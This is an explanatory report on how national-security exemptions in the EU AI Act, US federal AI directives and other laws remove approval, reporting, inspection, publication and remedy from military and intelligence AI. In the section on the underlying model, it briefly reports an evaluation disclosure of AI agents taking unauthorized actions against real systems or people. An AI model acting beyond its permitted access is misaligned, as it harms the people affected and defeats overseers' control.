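# National-Security Exemptions in AI Regulation

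## What a national-security exemption does to AI oversight

A national-security exemption is a clause that removes military, intelligence or national-security uses of artificial intelligence from a rule that would otherwise cover them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains one. US federal directives on agencies' use of AI exclude "national security systems", the legal category for information systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. China's rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public. Such clauses usually apply at all times, with no need for an emergency declaration and no end date.

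Suppose a company sells two tools built on the same AI model in one EU country. A public hospital buys one to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department, and an intelligence agency buys the other to rank people for surveillance. Both tools judge urgency from incomplete records, and both can rank a person too high or too low.

The hospital's tool counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes, among its worked examples, emergency-department systems that prioritise patients, provided they make no clinical assessment. High-risk status brings five kinds of duties, which can also serve as a checklist for any exemption.

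| Function | What it achieves | Duty for the hospital's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Someone checks the system before it affects anyone | The developer completes a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements; a public hospital assesses the effect on fundamental rights |
| Reporting of incidents | A regulator learns of failures | The developer reports serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale |
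| Inspection by outsiders | People who neither built nor use the system can examine it | The authority can demand documents; bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain them through it |
| Publication | The public can learn that the system exists | The developer registers the system in an EU database |
| Remedy | Affected people can seek an explanation or redress | A patient can complain to the authority and ask the hospital to explain a decision |

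The agency does not have to do any of this. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the Act's text, which says the Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The company still has the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models because it also sells the underlying model to civilians, but nothing in the right-hand column of the table applies.

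Oversight of the hospital's tool is weaker than the table may suggest. For this category of tool, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside certifier. Registration and the rights assessment, which the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes, reveal much less than an independent test would. The core duties have not started either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved their start for tools like this one from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The agency has no corresponding date to prepare for.

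An exemption can remove only the oversight that civilian rules provide, and in many countries they provide little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the rules of jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions it mapped are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found no agency with authority to restrict the most capable models before they are built into products.

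### The model under both tools

The company's model is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Lawmakers use computing power as a stand-in for capability. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, and the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. As Schwab and colleagues point out, training determines what a model can do, and every system built on the model inherits those capabilities.

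Any fault in the company's model also reaches both customers. One such fault is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, disclosed nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people.

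The model is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses, as most AI does. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) lists synthetic weather radar and alternatives to satellite navigation as research that interests both the civilian and national-security sectors, and cyber operations, targeting, and command and control among the likely military applications. An exempt programme is any development or use of AI that falls under a national-security exemption. With dual-use technology, nobody can tell from the software alone whether a programme is exempt, because that depends on the programme's purpose.

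### Standing exemptions, case-by-case exemptions and emergencies

The agency in the example has a standing exemption, which applies automatically and permanently. The agency does not request it, and nobody declares, signs or renews it.

A named official grants a case-by-case exemption for a particular facility or activity, usually for a limited time and with a report. Article 46 of the AI Act also allows this kind of exemption. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority can allow a specific high-risk system into use before the developer has finished the conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, and only for a limited period while the assessment continues. A hospital that needed its triage tool in the first week of an epidemic would use this procedure. An auditor or a judge could later read the application, the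 decision and the end date.

An emergency suspension is broader, setting rules aside for as long as a declared crisis lasts. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is a demanding example. A state may set aside (or "derogate from") some of its obligations under the Convention in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend certain protections, including the ban on torture. It must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what measures it has taken and why.

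The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) shows that judges have given these conditions some force. Article 15 does not apply without an official and public notice. A twelve-day delay before notifying was acceptable, but three months was too long. The state must keep the need for its measures under permanent review. In 2021 the Court rejected Armenia's derogation because the state had not shown that post-election demonstrations in Yerevan threatened the life of the nation.

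The Court's factsheet, *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022), describes derogation as "temporary, limited and supervised". "Temporary" is the weakest of these terms, because the case law has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, and the one in Northern Ireland lasted many years.

According to the text of the US National Emergencies Act on GovInfo, a declared emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress. Presidents easily meet this requirement. The oldest emergency in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), over Iran, dates from November 1979, and President Trump continued it in November 2025. But the deadline still has legal effect, and an emergency over Russian uranium expired under it in June 2013, although a newer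 order by then protected the same property. A later Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that few meaningful checks remain on the president's emergency powers. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has in practice needed a two-thirds majority to end an emergency over the president's veto, and courts often treat a challenge to the declaration itself as a political question. In January 2026, President Trump extended a "National Energy Emergency" for another year without further explanation.

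Neither regime restrains governments very much, but both require a government to put its name and a date on a public document, which a standing exemption never does. That has some value even when courts defer to the government. Greene (2020), a legal scholar writing about the coronavirus lockdowns, argued that governments that take exceptional powers without declaring a derogation risk making those powers normal.

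### What "standing suspension of oversight" means

The phrase has a testable meaning if one applies it to a single function at a time. Take incident reporting. An exemption is a standing suspension of incident reporting when all of the following hold:

- a rule would otherwise require the reports;
- the exemption lifts that requirement without anyone declaring or deciding anything;
- no expiry date or review brings the requirement back;
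- no other rule obliges the exempt programme to make equivalent reports.

The same clause can meet this test for publication and fail it for inspection.

The effect of an exemption depends largely on whether other rules replace the ones it removes. An exempt intelligence programme may still have residual oversight from internal directives, an inspector general (an official who audits the agency from within government), a legislative committee and the courts. If an inspector general with technical staff tests a surveillance tool before the agency switches it on, approval and inspection continue under a different body.

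The EU's July 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements for some regulated products, such as medical devices, where other EU law protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify which systems and requirements are affected, and the European Parliament or the Council can object. The national-security exclusion has no equivalence test, so an agency is exempt even if its government has put nothing in the Act's place.

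Schwab and colleagues recorded confirmed absences of rules as data in their survey, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a defence rule is absent or just unpublished. The other four functions are therefore harder to judge when rules aren't published.

The comparison with emergencies is imperfect in other ways too. The AI Act never covered intelligence agencies, so the exemption doesn't interrupt a rule already in force, as a suspension does. It also leaves basic rights unchanged, whereas a derogation limits them. A person whom the agency wrongly ranks keeps the right to privacy under the Convention, though they would have to learn of the ranking before they could invoke that right.

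### Reasons for the exemptions, and replies

Governments and legislators justify national-security exemptions mainly by citing secrecy, speed, the division of powers between authorities, and the law that already binds armed forces. These are serious reasons, but each supports a narrower exemption than the AI Act's.

Secrecy is a strong argument against publication, because a register entry for the agency's tool could reveal to its targets what the agency collects, and a published incident report could reveal to an adversary where the tool fails. The argument is much weaker against inspection or reporting, because an inspector with a clearance can read a classified file and an agency can report failures through a classified channel. The AI Act already takes this approach to police and border systems, whose developers register them in a non-public part of the EU database. Remedy is harder to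 reconcile with secrecy, because people who never learn that a system has flagged them cannot complain. A cleared inspector helps them only if the inspector has the power to act on their behalf.

The argument from speed is that a commander under attack cannot wait for paperwork, and armed forces want AI partly because it allows faster decisions. Legislators have faced this problem before with police and civil protection authorities. Under the European Commission's *Recital 130*, which reproduces the reasoning behind Article 46, these authorities may put a high-risk system into service without prior authorisation in duly justified situations. They must request authorisation during or promptly after the use, and stop if it is refused. Reporting an incident the day after an operation does not slow the operation down, and the argument hardly applies to training a frontier model, which takes months.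 It keeps some force where software changes constantly, because an armed force that updated its systems every week would be using the emergency procedure all the time.

A looser version of the speed argument concerns national competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this argument through US Vice President Vance's speech at the 2025 AI summit in Paris and AI companies' submissions to the US government. It concludes that officials who equate AI leadership with national security create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". But this version would free the hospital's supplier from regulation as readily as the agency's, so it cannot explain why the law should treat the two differently.

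In the EU, the argument for the exemption with the most legal weight is the division of powers. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and the legislators relied on it in *Recital 24* of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* disputes the legal argument, setting the exclusion against EU case law and stressing how hard it is to separate national security from public security, which the Act does regulate. A better reply accepts the division of powers completely but holds that it gives member states no reason to leave their agencies without rules. Any member state's parliament could apply the Act's duties to its own intelligence service by ordinary legislation.

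For military uses, the legislators also pointed, in the same recital, to public international law as the more suitable framework. That law covers part of the checklist. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to review the legality of new weapons, which is a form of approval before use. But one body of law need not exclude another. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights interpreted the European Convention's right to liberty in line with the Geneva Conventions, even though the United Kingdom had not derogated from it. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Court compared the two regimes article by article to see whether they conflicted. It also held, however, that events in the active phase of the fighting lay outside Russia's jurisdiction under the European Convention, which limits this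 approach. More important for the agency in the example, the law of armed conflict governs hostilities, so it barely applies to an intelligence service that sorts its own country's residents in peacetime. It also doesn't require anyone to report a misaligned model.

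## The exclusion in the EU AI Act and the laws that resemble it

Article 2(3) excludes the intelligence agency's tool from the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision together with Recital 24, the part of the preamble that gives the legislators' reasons. The recital contains the fullest rules on tools with both military and civilian uses, but recitals only help courts interpret an EU law and are not binding.

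### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under the first sentence, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect the Member States' legal powers over national security. The reference to Union law changes little, since an EU regulation cannot reach further than EU law does. The rest of the sentence protects a state's powers whatever type of entity it entrusts with the work. A government that hires a company to run an interception system therefore keeps the same freedom as one that uses its own staff.

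The second sentence excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion is narrow because of the word "exclusively": a single civilian purpose ends it. "In so far" limits the exclusion to the military, defence or national-security use of a system, so the Act still applies when a hospital uses the same program. The exclusion also covers use "with or without modification", so an army can use an unmodified commercial product for these purposes outside the Act.

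The Act normally applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use what its system produces. According to Recital 22, this prevents a European firm from avoiding the Act by sending its data to a contractor outside the EU and receiving the results. The third sentence of Article 2(3) makes an exception where the output is used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Suppose an American company analyses satellite images on servers in Virginia and sends a Polish army unit a list of suspicious vehicles. The Act would not apply to the company, but it could if the same list also went to the police for a smuggling investigation.

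Article 2(4) exempts foreign police and judicial authorities that cooperate with European ones under an international agreement, but only if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Article 2(3) sets no such condition for Europe's own intelligence services.

The exclusion also applies to the Act's bans. Article 5 prohibits, among other things, software that builds face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But supplying the same software to an intelligence service purely for national security would not break the Act.

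### Purpose, not identity

Under Recital 24, the exclusion applies regardless of whether a public or a private body carries out the activity. Contractors can therefore rely on it, but agencies cannot claim it simply because they are security agencies. For example, an intelligence service that bought software to rank applicants for canteen jobs would have to argue that hiring canteen staff is a national-security purpose.

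The recital then deals with systems that have more than one purpose or change purpose over time.

| Situation | Position under Recital 24 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to an army, for defence | Outside the Act | Nobody |
| A company sells one system for both defence and policing | Inside the Act, although the army's own use stays outside | The company |
| An army uses a system that a company sells to civilians | The army's use is outside the Act; the civilian product stays inside | The company, for the civilian product |
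| Police borrow an army's system, even temporarily | Inside the Act for as long as the police use it | The police |

A company that sells its product to both an army and a police force has to make it comply, but a company that sells only to the army does not. If the police later borrow the army's copy, the police become responsible for making it comply. This gives a supplier some reason to sell to the military first and let the product spread from there.

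Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar writing on Verfassungsblog in December 2024, doubted that many suppliers would exploit this. They would have to maintain two versions of a product, one that complied with the Act and one that did not, and a version purely for national security might not be profitable. Higher military spending makes such a version more likely to be profitable, and Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, as saying that Europe is "radically increasing defense investments".

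A harder problem is distinguishing national security from public security, which the Act regulates. The Act defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but it does not define national security.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice described national security as the protection of "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", including against terrorism. As Verfassungsblog shows, other EU texts describe public security in nearly the same terms. The Court separated the two by how serious and specific the threat is. National security concerns severe threats that are present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disorder and serious crime. A judge can apply that test to a particular operation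 after the event, but a developer can hardly apply it when a product goes on sale, because nobody yet knows what threats the customer will use it against.

According to eucrim, the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices call for a narrow reading of the Act's exclusions. But guidelines do not bind courts. A regulator can dispute an agency's reading of "exclusively" only if it knows that the system exists, and the agency does not have to disclose it.

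### How national security entered the text

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". It did not mention intelligence services or national security.

The Council, in which the national governments sit, added both defence and national security to the exclusion in late 2022. The change reflected "the will of a number of Member States", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Verfassungsblog traces almost the same wording to the Council's 2021 position on the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on confidential communications, where governments were responding to the Court's 2020 judgments. That proposal never became law, so the AI Act was the first law to include the wording.

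On 6 December 2022, the day ministers met to adopt the Council's position, the German civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch published *The Council's General Approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* (2022), which criticised the exemptions for security authorities and blamed the German government in particular for accepting them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology later made similar criticisms, fearing that governments would classify ordinary state activities, such as border management, as national security.

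Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 kept the Commission's exclusion, which covered only military systems. According to European Sources Online, the negotiators reached an informal agreement that December, and Parliament formally approved the result in March 2024 and the Council in May. The governments kept the national-security exclusion in the text, but the final article restored the word "exclusively", which the Commission had used for military systems and the Council's version had left out. The first sentence of Recital 24 still omits the word. A government that wants a wide exclusion can cite that sentence, though its opponents can answer that the binding article prevails.

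Police forces remained under the Act but obtained exceptions. *Automating Authority*, an investigation by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, describes lobbying by the European Clearing Board, an informal body of senior police officers. According to an internal document, the board brought about "important changes in the Council position" on remote biometrics, on how the Act classifies systems and on the publication of police systems. So a military tool that moves to the police comes back under the Act, but under a reduced version of its rules.

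### Whether the EU Treaty requires the exclusion

The governments' legal case depends on the words "sole responsibility" in Article 4(2) of the Treaty. If the EU has no power over national security, the exclusion merely restates an existing limit.

The Court of Justice considered that argument in two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned a British law that let ministers order telecommunications companies to hand bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18 and joined cases) concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep records of everybody's communications. Several governments argued that these measures served national security and so lay outside EU law.

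The Court disagreed, holding that a state's national-security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The laws imposed duties on private companies, and the EU's privacy rules already governed how those companies handled data. But where a government intercepts communications with its own means and imposes no duty on a company, the Court held that national law applies, along with the European Convention on Human Rights.

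*La Quadrature du Net* also dealt with a French law that required companies to screen communications data automatically for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this only while the state faced a serious threat that was genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body had to be able to review the decision to require screening, and a person had to re-examine each match before the authorities took action against anyone. These conditions resemble the AI Act's rules on human oversight, and the Court imposed them even though the programme's whole purpose was national security.

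Scholars draw two conclusions about the AI Act. In the Verfassungsblog article, Vogiatzoglou writes that Article 2(3) arguably goes against the case law, because it exempts private contractors as fully as state agencies even though the Court distinguished between them. On this view, the case law prevails over the Act because it is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above a regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) make the more modest claim that the Treaty did not require the legislators to exempt these systems.

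The Court's 2020 judgment casts more doubt on the Treaty argument for the exclusion than on the exclusion itself. The Court was interpreting a privacy directive that already covered telecommunications companies, and it did not hold that the EU must regulate every company that works for an intelligence service. Parliament and the Council are generally free to leave a subject out of a law, as they did with purely personal uses of AI. A judge could therefore reject the argument in Recital 24 that the Treaty requires the exclusion, and still apply Article 2(3) as written because the legislators were free to make that political choice.

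Governments can reasonably object to the wider claim. Intelligence services buy much of their technology, so an EU rule that reached every contractor would in practice govern how a state equips its services. That is hard to reconcile with the word "sole" in the Treaty. The Court rejected a similar objection in 2020, but its judgments had less effect in France than the claimants had hoped. The government asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to disregard the ruling as beyond the Court's powers. The Conseil refused in April 2021, but it allowed general data retention to continue because of the threat at the time, provided that the government regularly reviewed the need for it.

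Constantino and van der Linden also consider a practical defence of the exclusion: national law may provide the same safeguards. The Dutch intelligence services act of 2017 requires agencies to attend to data quality and use trustworthy algorithmic models, which comes close to some of the AI Act's requirements. The argument works for the Netherlands but not for countries whose intelligence services have weaker rules.

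The 2020 judgments have their most certain effect in data-protection law. The EU's data-protection laws also exclude national security, but the Court reads that exclusion as covering only purely governmental activity. Verfassungsblog argues that EU data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when an agency's AI system analyses data that an internet company first collected. That could give a wrongly flagged person a legal claim, but it would not require anyone to test the system or report its failures.

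The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3) itself. No case on it had reached the Court by December 2024. Statewatch expects substantial litigation over the Act, including over the scope of the national-security exclusion. Such cases usually begin when somebody contests a regulator's decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans a year after they began to apply.

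### A border tool that moves from an army to the police

Suppose a company develops software that uses cameras, drones and a watchlist to detect people near a border at night and identify them by their faces. An EU country's army buys it to watch for saboteurs from a hostile neighbour.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes most research and testing before a product goes on sale, and Article 2(3) excludes the product's sale to the army and the army's use of it.

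The first difficulty arises before any loan, when the same cameras also detect migrants and the army starts passing their positions to the border service. A recital on migration, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons" in border control as high-risk. Since the type of entity does not matter, this use should fall under the Act even though soldiers operate the system. The government could reply that the crossings themselves threaten national security, and nobody outside the government would need to approve that claim. This reply is realistic, because governments on the EU's eastern border have described crossings organised from Belarus as a hybrid attack.

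The army then lends the software to the police for six weeks to catch smugglers. Recital 24 expressly brings a system under the Act even if its new use is temporary, so the police must make sure the software complies. They would need documents on how the company trained and tested it, which the company may be unable to share if the army has classified them.

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights network EDRi, whom Besliu interviewed, argues that a check at this point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what they assumed. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Both can be right, because military certification may show that the software works in fog and under jamming without showing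 how often it mistakes one civilian for another. The police need to know that error rate, but an army looking for saboteurs may never have measured it.

The police's obligations also depend on the date of the loan. The amending regulation of July 2026 left Article 2(3) unchanged but moved several deadlines. The dates below come from that regulation's text in the Official Journal of the European Union and from the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

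| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's scope, including Article 2(3), and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including policing and border control |
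| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

The exclusion took effect almost three years before the main duties from which it exempts the army. If the loan took place in December 2026, the police would have to obey the bans, including the one on live face recognition in public places, which has exceptions for certain serious cases. The duties for high-risk systems would not yet apply to them.

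If the army lends the software to the police in 2028, the amended text does not clearly settle when the police must meet the high-risk requirements. A high-risk system already in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, or by August 2030 at the latest if public authorities are its intended users. The amending regulation counts from the date when the first unit of the same type and model lawfully went on the market or into service. If the army's purchase counts as that first unit, the police can use the software for two years without meeting the requirements. If it does not count, because the Act did not apply to that sale, they must comply from the first day.

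When the six weeks end and the software returns to the army, the Act no longer applies to it. No EU body would necessarily have noticed. Besliu found that no EU institution tracks even EU-funded military AI once a project ends. The European Defence Fund has supported EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by the Spanish company Indra to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Indra also markets a product called IndraMind for both defence and civil infrastructure. Nothing suggests that Indra has improperly moved technology from EU-GUARDIAN to IndraMind, but an outsider would struggle to find out.

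### Comparable clauses in other laws

Schwab and colleagues call the EU's exclusion the clearest instance of its kind and report that comparable carve-outs "recur across the sample" of twenty jurisdictions. This supports calling such clauses common, but it does not establish what proportion of jurisdictions have them. The survey left out defence and national-security instruments, so it cannot show how often countries have adopted other rules for the exempted uses.

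The wording varies more than the frequency might suggest.

| Law | What falls outside it | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems for exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes | No safeguard required |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | National defence entirely; states also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security | National-security activities must respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions |
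| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI solely for national defence or national security | A presidential decree specifies what qualifies |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | Specified work of the intelligence services, the national cybersecurity agency, the armed forces and the police | The work must respect constitutional rights |
| Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025 | Products and activities under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies | The government could add other bodies by regulation |

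The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Constantino and van der Linden note that a December 2023 draft exempted only "essential" national security interests, but the final text dropped the word "essential". The exemption's human-rights condition is better than none, but it mainly repeats duties that the states already have under other treaties. A Verfassungsblog post calls the exemption particularly hard to justify because the same organisation's European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope.

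South Korea's clause, like the EU's, requires a sole purpose, but it leaves a decree to define what is exempt. The executive still decides what to exempt, but it must write down general criteria that critics can read. In the EU, each agency and supplier interprets "national security" for itself unless a regulator or a court intervenes.

Italy's law lists particular bodies and tasks, so its exclusion is easier to identify. But the list cannot widen the EU's exclusion, because an EU regulation prevails over national law. If the Italian cybersecurity agency used a high-risk system partly to protect ordinary public services, the system could be exempt from the Italian law and still come under the AI Act.

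The Canadian bill based its exemption on who controlled a system rather than on the system's purpose. A contractor's software would have been exempt whenever the head of an intelligence agency directed its use, even for a task unrelated to national security, such as ranking applicants for canteen jobs.

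## The US exclusion of national security systems and the rules that replace it

The US exclusion depends on the computer system in which an agency uses AI. Suppose the company from the first example also sells its two tools to the US government. A federal veterans' hospital buys the one that ranks emergency patients, and an intelligence agency buys the one that ranks people for surveillance. White House directives require the hospital to test its tool, assess its effects on patients and list it publicly. The directives do not cover the intelligence agency's tool, because it runs inside a "national security system", a category Congress defined in 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6).

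### The statutory test

The category covers any information system, including a telecommunications system, that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organisation runs on an agency's behalf. A server in a company's data centre can therefore qualify. Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks* counts contractors and civilian agencies among the operators of these systems.

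A system must also meet at least one of six conditions.

| Condition | Example of an AI use that would meet it |
|---|---|
| Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities | Sorting intercepted messages |
| It involves cryptologic activities related to national security | Looking for weaknesses in a foreign army's encryption |
| It involves command and control of military forces | Recommending which unit should respond to an attack |
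| It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon | Guiding a missile |
| It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions | Forecasting the weather over a target |
| Procedures for classified information protect it at all times | Any tool on a permanently classified network |

The statute's condition on mission-critical systems excludes routine administration, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. This exclusion doesn't apply to the other conditions, so a payroll program that always runs under the procedures for classified information still qualifies as a national security system. A program that schedules fuel deliveries to air bases may or may not qualify, because logistics is listed as a routine application but an air campaign cannot continue without fuel.

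A system loses its exclusion from the EU's AI Act if it has even one civilian purpose, but the US definition of a national security system has no such limit. It covers any system whose use "involves" intelligence activities, even if the system also serves ordinary criminal investigations. Each agency applies the definition to its own systems, with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body. Congress took most of the definition's conditions from a 1981 law that exempted military computer purchases from general procurement rules, and none of the conditions concerns what an AI model can do or how it might fail.

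### What the exclusion removes

The hospital's duties come from M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB oversees federal agencies for the president. M-25-21 excludes any AI that an agency uses as part of a national security system. OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, has the same exclusion, so its purchasing rules do not apply to the intelligence agency's contract either.

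AI counts as "high-impact" under M-25-21 when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that tools for assessing patients' risks meet this test. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document a set of minimum practices for high-impact tools, and they must stop using any tool that does not comply. For the triage tool, the practices are:

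- testing before use, with a plan for reducing the risks;
- an impact assessment, which a reviewer from the same agency who did not help to develop the tool must check, and which the official who accepts the remaining risk must sign;
- monitoring for harmful effects and changes in performance;
- training for staff, human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- a human review and an appeal for affected patients, where appropriate, and a way for the public to comment.

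The exclusion therefore removes publication, remedy and approval before use. M-25-21 provides little incident reporting or outside inspection, so the exclusion removes little of either. The independent reviewer works for the agency, and no provision requires the hospital to report failures to a regulator, although OMB can ask for its documents.

If the hospital cannot carry out one of the practices, its department's chief AI officer can grant a case-by-case waiver of that practice for the tool. The officer must make the decision personally, give reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within thirty days and certify every year that it is still valid. The department also publishes a summary of the waiver, as far as law and policy allow. The intelligence agency's tool needs no waiver, so no official has to explain in writing why it went into use without an impact assessment.

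Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, a duty that Congress put into law in 2022. M-25-21 exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, even for their ordinary office software.

Intelligence agencies are also exempt as institutions from the minimum practices. If an intelligence agency used AI on an unclassified network to rank applicants for canteen jobs, the software would not be a national security system, because personnel management is routine administration. The Office of Management and Budget would still only encourage the agency to follow the minimum practices. The EU's AI Act gives agencies no such blanket exemption.

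M-25-21 has other limits that matter for advanced AI. It does not cover basic or applied research unless the research is meant to produce a particular application for an agency. Its definition of "agency" excludes government-owned, contractor-run defence research laboratories such as Los Alamos, although work they do on an agency's behalf may still be covered. It also regulates only the government's own use of AI, not the companies that train frontier models, so its exclusion of national security systems does not reduce oversight of those companies.

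### The framework of October 2024

OMB justifies the exclusion by pointing out that other policies govern national security systems. From October 2024 to June 2026, the most specific of these policies came from National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies the memorandum as applying mainly to the government.

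NSM-25 came with a public framework for AI in national security systems. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the framework as banning some uses, identifying high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and setting minimum practices for managing their risks. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and they could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

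High-impact uses included identifying a person in real time from biometric data alone in order to take military action against them. For such uses, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators and monitor the results. A chief AI officer could waive a required practice in writing, initially for up to a year. Agencies also kept an annual inventory of their high-impact uses but did not have to publish it.

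The framework still required testing and a risk assessment before the intelligence agency could use its surveillance tool, but the agency carried out both itself. A person whom the tool wrongly ranked gained no right of appeal. The framework was in force for only nineteen months, and the public has little evidence of how well agencies followed it.

The Biden administration also gave NIST, a civilian body, a part in testing frontier models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that this testing was voluntary. He writes that the new policy brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the supplier's contract.

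### What NSPM-11 put in its place

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" immediately but gave officials ninety days to write replacement rules. Unless they finished at once, there was no government-wide list of banned uses or minimum practices for AI in national security systems for part of the summer. Older documents still applied, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence agencies' ethical principles.

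Section 3(c) assigns the new policy to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems. The policy must contain "implementation and reporting requirements". It should also "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". This wording would permit a policy that copied every minimum practice, or one that, because the drafters judged the rest inappropriate, adopted only staff training.

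The administration took a firmer approach to cybersecurity a week later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires national security systems to "meet or exceed" the protection of NIST's civilian cybersecurity standards unless the committee provides otherwise. The committee can also direct an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system from a security threat. NSPM-11 sets no such minimum for AI governance, even though the same committee helps write the rules for the same systems. Secrecy cannot explain the difference, because the cybersecurity rules protect the same secrets.

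Section 3(d) orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but it came with a detailed public framework. Without such a framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the new annex restores the old bans or makes exceptions to the public text.

Section 5(e) of the memorandum also orders a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with guidance on basic security practices. Section 5(f) orders standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security. Officials had to submit both documents for review within 120 days, but the memorandum sets no date for publishing them.

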